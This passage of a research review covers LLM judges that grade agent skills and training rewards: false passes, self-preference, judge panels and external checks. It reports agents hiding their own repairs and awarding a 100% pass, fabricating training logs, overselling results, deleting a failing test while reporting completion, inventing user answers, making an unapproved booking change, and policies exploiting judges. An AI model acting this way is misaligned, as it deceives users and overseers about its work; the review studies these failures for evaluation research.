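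The judges that Sun and colleagues tested on computer-use tasks fall on both sides of that threshold, accepting between 11% and 54% of failed runs. A rule with a lower threshold is even easier to defeat. *SkillMentor* (2026) removes a skill when its success rate falls below 5%, so if a judge decided which runs succeeded, accepting 5% of failures would be enough to protect a useless skill.

### What happens when retirement stops

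*The Blind Curator* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind Ratchet, studies this problem. The group's earlier guarantee that an agent with a skill library could not perform far worse than it would without skills assumed an unbiased score. The paper analyses mathematically what happens when the reward is corrupted, then tests the result on report writing, with code generation as a cross-check.

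The researchers started with a deterministic reward, which always gives the same output the same score, and added errors to it, so they knew exactly which faults they had introduced. A failure under a real judge would be hard to trace to one fault, because the judge may be lenient, inconsistent and biased toward long answers all at once.

Skill retirement still worked when the grader's errors were symmetric. It stopped working once false passes, meaning failures graded as successes, rose beyond a sharp threshold, and no amount of extra data restored it. This happened in both kinds of task and at different failure rates. Only graders with almost no false passes, much like a program that checks the answer, avoided the problem.

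However, the quality of work fell only where the false passes also left the agent with too few recorded failures to write new skills. Ratchet's requirement of three similar failures shows how this can happen. If a mistake occurs exactly three times and the judge misses 40% of failures, the chance that all three reach the log is only 22%.

In the other cases, quality held steady and no overall measure showed that retirement had stopped. The limit on the library's size may partly explain this. If the judge is equally lenient towards every skill, the worst skill still has the lowest score, so a new skill can replace it even when the retirement rule never fires. *The Blind Curator* counts these removals separately, because high turnover can make a library look as if it is retiring its bad skills.

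The researchers propose an audit before deployment, in which an operator plants known defects in pieces of work and counts how many of those pieces the judge passes. The audit takes little effort and directly estimates the judge's false-positive rate. The estimate could be too low, though, if planted defects are easier to notice than the agent's own mistakes.

### Comparing results with and without the skill

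Part of the weakness is that Ratchet compares the agent's results with a fixed threshold rather than with its success rate without the skill. The rule would therefore retire a skill that raised success on some problems from 26% to 40%, and keep one that lowered success on other tasks from 65% to 50%.

A comparison would also be less distorted by a uniformly lenient judge. Suppose a skill lowers success from 50% to 20%, and the judge passes 40% of failures with or without the skill. The observed rate then falls from 70% to 52%, so the skill still looks harmful. But if the skill also teaches the agent to write persuasive summaries, and the judge therefore passes 70% of its failures, the observed rate with the skill is 76%, and the skill appears to help because the rate without it is only 70%.

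Comparisons can also mislead when a skill adds nothing, because the model may have already mastered the task or may fail with or without the skill. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a published rule that retires skills whose effect is close to zero. With each of four models, the rule removed more than half of the skills for tasks the model could not do either way, treating those tasks as if the model had mastered them.

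They recommend retiring a skill only when the model does well without it. False passes then have the opposite effect from the one in Ratchet. If a lenient judge overrates the model's unaided work, the library retires a skill that the model still needs. In their main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B was both the model under test and the judge, although it scored the work against written criteria that the agent never saw.

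### Can a judge assess what it cannot solve?

Some systems propose an edit to a skill's text, test it on a set of questions, and accept it only if the score improves. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked in *Competence, Not Accuracy* when a judge without an answer key could make that decision.

They model the judge as a second solver. It works out its own answer and accepts the candidate if the two match. Let c be the share of questions the judge can solve and k the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a right answer with probability c. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it accepts a wrong answer with probability (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1). The probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then:

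discrimination = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1)]

A judge that solves a quarter of four-option questions does no better than guessing, and its discrimination is also at chance, 0.5. The formula gives an upper limit because judges that share the agent's mistakes will do worse. The limit is similar to the one on judges that must solve the problem first, but it applies to ordinary judges by assuming that they solve the problem implicitly.

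The researchers tested this by having Claude Sonnet score the answers of Claude Haiku, the model whose skills they were improving. During these tests, they still used the answer key to decide which edits to accept.

| Task | Judge could solve | Predicted limit | Measured discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions, free text | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
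| Graduate science, four options | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The results for the first two tasks come only from comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, because a judge could otherwise score above chance just by recognising easy questions. On the factual questions, this correction lowered the result from 0.86 to 0.74. The science result has no such correction and may be too high.

Haiku's results as a judge of the same answers are more relevant to self-judgement. Haiku could solve 63.3% of the factual questions, more than Sonnet could, but its discrimination on them was only 0.63, possibly because it repeated the mistakes it had made when answering. On the science questions, its discrimination was 0.79, above the predicted limit of 0.69. The researchers attribute this to the missing correction for difficulty or to an underestimate of Haiku's ability.

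The assumption that a judge solves the problem itself to judge an answer is also doubtful. Zhou's judge could solve nearly all of its mathematics problems but still accepted most of its own wrong answers, so being able to solve a problem isn't enough to judge answers to it reliably. It isn't always necessary either, because running a program or checking the units of an answer can expose a mistake without a full solution. *Competence, Not Accuracy* explicitly excludes such cases.

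In a small follow-up, the researchers let judges decide which edits to accept. A judge passed their screening if its discrimination was reliably above chance.

| Task | Who decided | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Factual questions | Judge that passed screening | 0% | 44% | 82.5% |
| Factual questions | Judge that failed screening | 33% | 33% | 84.2% |
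| Factual questions | Random choice | 33% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 0% | 0% | 36.3% |
| Mathematics | Judge that failed screening | 50% | 50% | 23.8% |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 25% | 25% | 35.0% |

The judge that passed never accepted a harmful edit, but it rejected so many good ones that the final skill was no better than one built from random decisions. With only two or three runs per row, the differences on factual questions could be due to chance. In mathematics, the judge's runs all ended below the random ones, so using a judge that can't do the task may be worse than using no judge.

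### Judges on real agent work

Agent tasks give a judge more to inspect than a single answer. For *SkillTV-Bench*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 681 runs by agents that had used skills, on 50 tasks from fields such as finance, robotics and office work. Judges decided whether each run had succeeded. They could see the instructions, the record of the run, the skills and the resulting files, but not the official result.

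The evaluation used 203 of the runs. The published scores imply that 47 had succeeded and 156 had failed, which gives these acceptance rates:

| Judge | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 68% |
| Majority vote of judges | 85% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent with tools | 81% | 67% |
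| The same agent with refined judging instructions | 72% | 46% |

GPT-5.2 accepted failed runs slightly more often than successful ones. The best judge was right 58.6% of the time, less than the 77% it would have scored by rejecting every run. If a judge made errors at any of these rates, every skill, however bad, would have an expected pass rate above 45%, and in the long run Ratchet's rule would retire none of them. The benchmark is harder than everyday use, since it leaves out tasks on which every run succeeded or every run failed. Newer models may also do better.

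Claude Sonnet became a better judge because of instructions to plan its checks, look for specific evidence and record what it found; tools alone were not enough. An automated process had revised those instructions by studying mistakes on other tasks, which it identified using the official results. The instructions therefore depended on labels, even though the judge needed none while judging.

Fewer false passes also helped the judge choose among finished attempts. A single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time. Given ten attempts, the judge picked a successful one 45.5% of the time with refined instructions and 33.9% without them. GPT-5.2 picked a successful one 22.3% of the time, no better than a single attempt.

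### An agent that repairs the skill it is testing

Even a correct verdict on the result can mislead if the agent changed the skill during the test. Anand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AEVAL*, describe such a case at NVIDIA, where developers used an agent to test each new version of a skill. One skill failed on its first run because a configuration entry was missing. The agent added the entry without reporting it and ran the skill again. It then used the corrected output to write the conditions for passing, and gave the skill a 100% pass.

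The output may well have been correct, but the developer's original skill did not work, and other users would have hit the same error. Anand and colleagues call this self-correction bias. An agent will hide the defects of any skill it can repair. Testing only the final output would also miss them, because both the original skill and the agent's repair contributed to the result.

The AEVAL system changes the procedure in three ways. The agent writes the conditions before seeing any output. A separate grading agent then reads the record and the output files but cannot change them. A condition that was met only because of a repair counts as failed.

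One test of AEVAL used an image-segmentation skill with deliberately wrong command names. The agent corrected a name after an error, and a simple evaluation gave the skill 100%. AEVAL recorded three first-attempt errors and two repairs, and it marked the skill as failing the conditions that required it to work unmodified.

These individual cases don't show how often agents hide repairs. In two other test runs, the agent logged its own repairs, five in one and six in the other. Separating the roles also doesn't make the grader less lenient.

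### Honest mistakes and false reports

Agents may wrongly declare success because they overestimate how likely they are to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the most realistic estimates.

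Overconfidence can also build up during a long task. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, one agent described its work as "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It had made such statements after changing code or starting a job, without checking the results first.

A false report is different because the agent has evidence that its claim is wrong or has no basis for making it. For example, when a cluster of processors was unreachable, the agent in an early version of AEVAL generated a complete set of artificial training logs and graded them as a pass.

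Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, measured how often coding agents "oversell" their work, meaning that their reports would give the user a more favourable picture of it than the evidence supported. Its study, Selena Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), examined about 8,600 real sessions. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol challenged every case Claude had marked as severe.

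Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The published headline figure of around 2% therefore describes the public sessions, and the rate across both collections was about 1%. The two collections had different users and tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. Agents also severely weakened checks on their own work in 1.9% of the public sessions and almost none of Transluce's.

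In one session, an agent that was converting a set of tests deleted one that kept failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but marked the conversion as complete in its report to the user. In another, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer for each question and saved the answers as the user's decisions.

The rubric for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* separates such cases from honest errors by the evidence the agent had. The judge should not mark misreading a test summary as severe, because it is a mistake. Reporting a test result when no test ran counts as fabrication, even if the record doesn't show what the agent believed. The judge therefore doesn't have to guess at intentions, but the rates still depend on a model's reading of each session. They also miss much of what agents leave out, because the judge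 could mark a case as severe only if the record contained strong evidence.

A skill library logs both an honest mistake and a false report as a pass, and the rule for retiring skills treats them alike, but they need different remedies. A checker that compares the agent's claims with its tool outputs can catch a deleted test or an invented result, even if the checker couldn't do the task itself. When the agent has honestly misjudged its work, the record may contain nothing that contradicts the claim, so catching the error takes a more capable judge or a test of the result.

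## Reducing a judge's bias without outside labels

Developers can try to make a judge less biased without labelling its mistakes. They can hide who wrote an answer, change how the judge reaches its verdict, replace the judge, or show it more evidence. Which of these helps depends on what causes the bias.

### Hiding who wrote an answer

Hiding the writers' names addresses any bias that comes from telling a judge who wrote an answer. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score every answer from 1 to 10. The models repeated the scoring under three conditions: names visible with answers in random order, names hidden with answers in a fixed order, and names hidden with answers in random order.

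Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so hiding them removed a distortion. Self-preference remained, however. With names hidden and answers in random order, most models still scored their own answers higher than the other judges did. Order also affected scores. The model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order, but this effect may be partly specific to that model because each fixed position was always held by the same model.

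Self-scores also correlated less with models' accuracy on TruthfulQA (0.54) than scores from other models did (0.90). Self-preference may not explain all of this difference, because some judges were much stricter than others, and each score from the other models was averaged over 11 judges while each self-score came from only one.

Even when names are hidden, a judge may recognise its own style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to disguise the wording as well. Their judges compared a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage, each with a short explanation. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, another model replaced two words in that answer's explanation with synonyms. The judges then chose the right answer more often, with GPT-OSS-20B rising from 28% to 31% and Mistral-Small-24B from 27% to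 34%. Human annotators saw no difference in quality between the original and edited explanations.

Both judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Hiding authorship may not explain all of the improvement, because Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the edits and 7% afterwards.

A more thorough disguise made the bias worse. When the judge rewrote the other model's explanation in its own words, so that both had the same style, it chose its own wrong answer more often than it had with the original texts. Mahbub and Feng concluded that once style no longer separated the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with. No disguise can remove that preference without changing what the answer says. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* retested three judges on the same reading task and found that only one, Llama 4 Scout, chose its own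 wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The excess was 6.5 percentage points, out of a total rate of 35.3%.

The method also fits poorly into a self-training loop. Mahbub and Feng changed only one of the two answers in each test. When a model judges only its own answers, there is no other author whose answers could be confused with its own.

### Judging one criterion at a time

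A judge that forms a single overall impression may let a familiar style influence its view of an answer's other qualities. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of the five comparisons won overall. They used the same pairs of roughly equal quality that they had used to measure self-preference.

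The four judges tested (LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) had favoured themselves by 15 to 31 points. Their bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9, so the other three reductions averaged less than 20%.

The judges were still about as good at picking the better answer when one was clearly better. However, the bias measure counts only choices that a judge repeats when the order of the answers changes. If answering five questions made the judges more sensitive to order, the measured bias would shrink even if they were no fairer. Any faults shared by the two models that scored the answers would also affect the results.

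Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced bias less reliably. In the same study, it sometimes increased bias slightly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also found inconsistent effects, with self-preference apparently rising among Qwen models.

Separate criteria don't give the judge any new ability. If it has misunderstood a problem, it will probably misjudge both the accuracy and the logic of an answer. Pombal and colleagues' judges assessed programs on an objective criterion, whether each would pass a given test, and some still favoured their own programs that failed.

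### Changing the judge's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can alter the model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. Here they aim to counteract the internal state that leads to a biased verdict, without retraining the model or editing the answers.

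Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families voted on which summary was better. If Llama chose its own summary, the researchers called the choice justified when the vote agreed and unjustified when it did not. Their first method built the vector from averages:

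steering vector = average activations for unbiased verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts

Their second method started with a vector and adjusted it in small steps, making the wanted verdict more probable and the biased one less so. They built each kind of vector twice, once with prompts that told Llama which summary was its own and once with prompts that did not. For comparison, they also trained Llama with DPO and tried a prompt that warned it about self-preference. The warning did not change any of the unjustified choices. The table gives the share of verdicts that each of the other methods reversed:

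| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Adjusted vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Adjusted vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

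An ideal method would reverse every choice in the first column and none in the other two. The averaged vectors reverse nearly every choice Llama made in its own favour, justified or not. Suppose Llama chooses its own summary 100 times and 60 of those choices are justified. The averaged vector with authorship shown would correct about 39 mistakes but introduce 56 new ones, leaving only 43 correct verdicts. The best vector would leave about 71, and DPO about 73. DPO also reversed far fewer choices when Llama had correctly chosen the other summary.

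Barzdukas and colleagues steered only one judge in these tests. The method also depends on outside information, since they used other models' votes to decide which verdicts counted as biased. In a self-training loop, a vector that pushes the judge away from its own work has no clear use, because the judge wrote every candidate.

### Judges from other families

A judge from another model family does not score its own outputs, though it may still favour models related to it. Averaging the scores of a panel of judges can dilute such preferences. If one of three judges overrates a model by 12 points and the other two are neutral, the average is 4 points too high.

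Panels can also reduce ordinary errors, but only when their members make different ones. Suppose two judges each accept 40% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if both accept it. The share of wrong answers that pass is then:

share passing both = p² + φ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share that each judge accepts, and φ is the correlation between the two judges' false passes.

| Judges' false passes | φ | Wrong answers that pass both |
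|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 16% |
| Partly shared | 0.39 | 25% |
| Identical | 1 | 40% |

If the false passes are independent, the second judge catches 60% of the first judge's mistakes. If they are identical, it catches none.

The middle value of φ is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. Kohli converted the correlation into a number of independent votes:

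effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation]

For this panel the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

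Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people also disagreed about many of those sentences. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only about two votes on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with fixed correct choices.

Choosing judges from different developers helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than between them, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9.

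*SynthAVE* (2026), which used model judges to check labels for online shopping data, had more success with a panel. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Model family also mattered more, with a correlation between judges of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them.

A panel can be useful even if its best member does equally well alone, because a developer without known answers can't tell which member is best. But training can increase the number of errors the members share. Zhou's three-family panel came to accept far more wrong answers when it supplied the reward, and RLER's two policies also share mistakes that pooling their votes can't remove.

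### Giving the judge more evidence

A judge sometimes fails because it isn't shown the information it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not provide the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

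The researchers tested three judges, whose prices differed at least tenfold, on whether claims agreed with a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so access to the document mattered far more than the choice of judge.

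Giving a judge more text helps only if it is the right text. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source raised the number of false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A correct reference can also mislead a judge. Adding a good summary alongside the original news article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article. A story can be summarised in many acceptable ways, and the judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

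Missing evidence does more damage when a model acts on the judge's comments. In an instruction-following test, the first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised their drafts using comments from a judge that could not see the instructions, the share fell to 70%. Telling the models to revise without comments raised it from 84% to 87%, and giving them an exact list of failures from a checking program raised it to 90%. In practice, most judges can see the user's request, so this is a severe test. But in a smaller follow-up, hiding only the specific constraints from the judge did nearly as much harm.

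For agents, much of the evidence is in the software they have used. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web searches, files and databases, and office documents. Some judges read only the record of a run. Others could also use tools to search the web, query the database or inspect the finished document in a restored copy of the environment. The researchers scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision (here, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted):

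F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Judge | Record only | With tools and environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Both judges gained about 0.13. GPT-5-mini gained the most on presentations, where it rose from 0.45 to 0.76, and the least on database tasks, where it gained 0.02. Allowing more rounds of tool use improved the verdicts, but more reasoning effort did not reliably improve them. With tools, DeepSeek, but not GPT-5-mini, beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 0.75 and was the best judge that had only the record.

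A judge can reach these scores and still accept many failed runs. If half of the runs had succeeded, a judge that accepted 90% of the successes and 50% of the failures would have an F1 of 0.75. A judge that accepted every run would score 0.67. Tools do improve the judge, but Shi and colleagues' headline scores alone can't show whether it is strict enough to supply a training reward.

A judge that inspects the environment has some external supervision, because evidence such as the contents of a database after a task doesn't depend on what the agent reported. The judge still decides which tables to query, how to interpret the results and when to stop checking. Self-judgement and external supervision therefore differ by degree. A judge that reads only the agent's final message has almost no outside information, one that opens the finished file has more, and a test that a person wrote in advance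 leaves the judge nothing to decide. Verify by Doing falls between these extremes, because it received no outcome labels but could check its work with tools. Zhou's solve-first method adds no outside evidence, so it can only be as good as the judge's own solutions.

### Fair verdicts and correct verdicts

A judge without favouritism can still give wrong verdicts. If a remedy removed all of Llama-3.3-70B's measured self-preference on MMLU, the judge would still choose its own wrong answers about 42% of the time, compared with 65% before. A judge that chose at random would also show no favouritism, but about half of its verdicts would be wrong.

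A fair judge may be enough to rank models correctly on a leaderboard, provided it can tell good answers from bad ones at all. A training reward has to meet a stricter standard, because every wrong answer the judge accepts can teach the policy to repeat the mistake, even if the judge would have accepted the same answer from any other model.

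## What external supervision adds

Even a judge with no self-preference bias may lack information it needs. External supervision can supply facts about the world missing from the agent's record, knowledge the model lacks, a measure of error that stays fixed while the policy changes, and a statement of what people want.

### Facts that the agent's record leaves out

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave an agent a small website to edit so that more visitors would sign up. In each cycle, the agent proposed a change to the landing page, the sign-up steps or the text, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The system kept accepted changes and undid rejected ones.

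A program simulated visitors and counted the sign-ups. The count depended on four features: whether the landing page clearly invited visitors to sign up, the size of the page, the number of steps needed to sign up and the length of the text. It did not vary randomly between cycles. The program ran on a separate network, and the researchers confirmed at the start of every run that the agent could not reach it.

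They kept the agent and its task the same and compared three evaluators:

- The agent's own report: the system accepted any cycle in which the agent edited files and gave a reason for the change.
- A strong judge: a more capable model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, reject by default and watch for decorative additions that might put visitors off.
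- The sign-up counter: the system accepted a change only if sign-ups rose, and it told the agent the new count.

Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles. The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change was an improvement, but in 56% of them the change brought no improvement. Sign-ups averaged 33.3 at the start.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that did not help | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Peak sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
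|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 44% | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Sign-up counter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run that relied on the agent's reports, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three followed standard advice, such as adding a customer's testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91.

The strong judge made similar mistakes for reasons that sounded sensible. It accepted a short endorsement above the sign-up button because it judged that this added no clutter, and sign-ups fell by 10. It could calculate the page's size from the files, but the files didn't show how much size mattered to visitors.

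Park and Choi then set a task whose success was visible in the files. The page had to meet five requirements, such as including an email field and having 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now accepted every helpful change and rejected every unhelpful one, so its earlier failure came mainly from missing information. When changes were accepted based on the agent's own report, half of them still brought no improvement.

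The agent needed very little information from the counter. Final sign-ups averaged 113 when the agent saw the numbers and 110 when it learned only whether the system had accepted its change.

The study is a pilot with one open-ended task and one agent model. The strong judge's 44% error rate is based on nine accepted changes. The counter's error rate is zero by construction, because the same counter accepted the changes and scored them. A different formula for the visitors would have given the other evaluators different error rates. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. They had planned to count only changes that left sign-ups exactly the same, which would have given every evaluator an error rate of zero, because all the unhelpful changes the evaluators accepted lowered sign-ups.

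The experiment provides little evidence about self-preference, because the system accepted the agent's reports without asking it for a critical assessment, and the strong judge was a different model. The results do suggest that removing a judge's bias would not have given it information about how visitors behave.

Park and Choi had seen a similar problem on a real website, where an agent worked for six weeks and judged its own progress. The agent accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while measures such as visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This was a single case without a control.

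### Knowledge that the model would not have written

Skills written by experts can contain knowledge that a model would not supply itself. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in fields from finance to software engineering, such skills raised the average pass rate of 18 agent configurations by 16.6 points. Zhang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which skills written by models gave no improvement over having no skill.

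*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* tests what happens when models revise an expert's skills. Six models each rewrote the skills 30 times, with an instruction to find problems and improve the text but without seeing any tasks, results or judgements. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills.

The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. Every model did worse with its own final version than with the expert's original.

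To find out what the rewrites had lost, the researchers had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's text. They split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and a judge model checked how many of the ten versions contained each item. Averaged over three benchmarks, 84.2% of the items found in all ten of a model's own versions survived thirty rewrites, compared with 23.1% of those found in none. The rewrites therefore removed most of what only the expert had supplied.

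The researchers then put lost items back to see which ones mattered. The table gives average pass rates. LogicBench tests logical reasoning, and MedCalc-Bench tests medical calculations.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With lost items that the model sometimes wrote itself | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
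| With lost items that the model never wrote itself | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, the items that the model never wrote itself recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, twice as much as the other lost items. After thirty rewrites, using the LogicBench skills was no better than using no skill, and using the MedCalc-Bench skills was slightly worse.

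This experiment tests what happens without feedback, not the effect of biased verdicts. The two are the same only if the judge approves every rewrite. A judge that rejected some rewrites might have preserved more of the expert's knowledge, or less.

Outside feedback would not necessarily have prevented the loss either, because a test protects knowledge only if some task in the test requires it. A simpler protection was to leave the expert's text alone. The researchers marked the items that the model never wrote itself and added a note telling the agent to follow them closely. Without any feedback, each of the six models then passed more SkillsBench tasks, with an average gain of 4.8 points. The agents had not been making full use of the outside knowledge already in the document.

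### A measure of error that stays fixed

When a model votes on its own answers, or judges them with its current weights, training changes the reward along with the policy. Freezing the judge keeps the standard fixed, but Zhou's policy still learned to write errors that a frozen judge accepted. A good external check has a fixed standard and also accepts fewer errors that the policy could exploit.

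External checks do not always need human labels. He and colleagues give the example of integration. Finding a function with a given derivative can be hard, but a program can test a proposed answer by numerically comparing its derivative with the given one at several points. Another method rewards a model for predicting the next words of an existing text, which the model cannot change.

He and colleagues ran their own experiment on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 29, one solution is 8 × 3 + 5. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles and had each model check its own answers. They call this reward external because checking an answer is much easier than finding one, although each model was still judging itself.

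Both models did much better with this reward than with the average-logarithm confidence reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the policy trying to exploit the checker. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The smaller base model learned with only one of the two checking prompts. An instruction-trained version learned with both, improving from just over 60% to over 80%.

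These results are encouraging for self-judgement on tasks where the check is short and explicit. Zhou's judge had to find a mistake somewhere in a solution, while a Countdown judge only has to evaluate one expression. But a calculator could evaluate that expression without errors, and the researchers needed known answers to discover that one of their prompts did not work.

An external check on an agent can compare the state of a system with what the task required. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, although the booking's special requests field was still empty. A judge that read only the agent's reply could easily have passed it.

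Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, explain how ThinkingBox catches such failures. Each task gives the agent a company's policies, a set of tools, a database and a simulated customer. When the agent finishes, a program compares the database with the correct final state and looks for missing, wrong or extra changes. The reward combines all the checks:

reward = check 1 × check 2 × … × check m

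Each check scores 1 or 0, and a single failure makes the whole reward 0. The agent can take any route to the correct state. If it refunds the right customer but also opens a duplicate support ticket, it fails.

In *ThinkingBox* (2026), Kundu and Milletari used this reward to train Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks and tested it on 507 others. Its success rate on single attempts rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. The gain in reliability may be somewhat smaller, because the earlier paper gives the untrained model a rate of 10.9%, or about 55 tasks.

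In one test task, a traveller wanted to exchange a hotel suite for a deluxe room, which needed a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

Li and colleagues did not train the same model on its own judgements, so their experiment does not show how much the external reward adds. The closest comparison is still Zhou's exact-match control on mathematics. Some gains may not depend on what the reward measures. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* discusses older models that improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards.

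A pass or fail result also carries much less information than an expert's document. It can make successful attempts more likely, but it cannot supply facts the model lacks. Researchers therefore disagree about whether such rewards add ability or mainly bring out what the model could already do. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that rewarding correct answers also encourages correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses.

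### A statement of what people want

An accurate measurement can still reward the wrong thing. In one of Park and Choi's runs, the agent removed the step that verified a new user's email address. Sign-ups rose by 7, so the counter scored the change as an improvement. The strong judge had rejected the change because it would bring in more unverified accounts, a sensible objection if the owner wants real customers. The counter gave better information than the judge about the number of sign-ups, but none about which ones were worth having.

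For tasks with no answer key, people can state what they want in a rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) tested this on a skill for writing reviews. One model graded the reviews against a rubric, and a second model revised the skill using the criteria that the reviews had failed. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written reviews, the average score rose from 0.58 with a vague skill to 0.74 with the revised one. An expert's skill scored 0.78.

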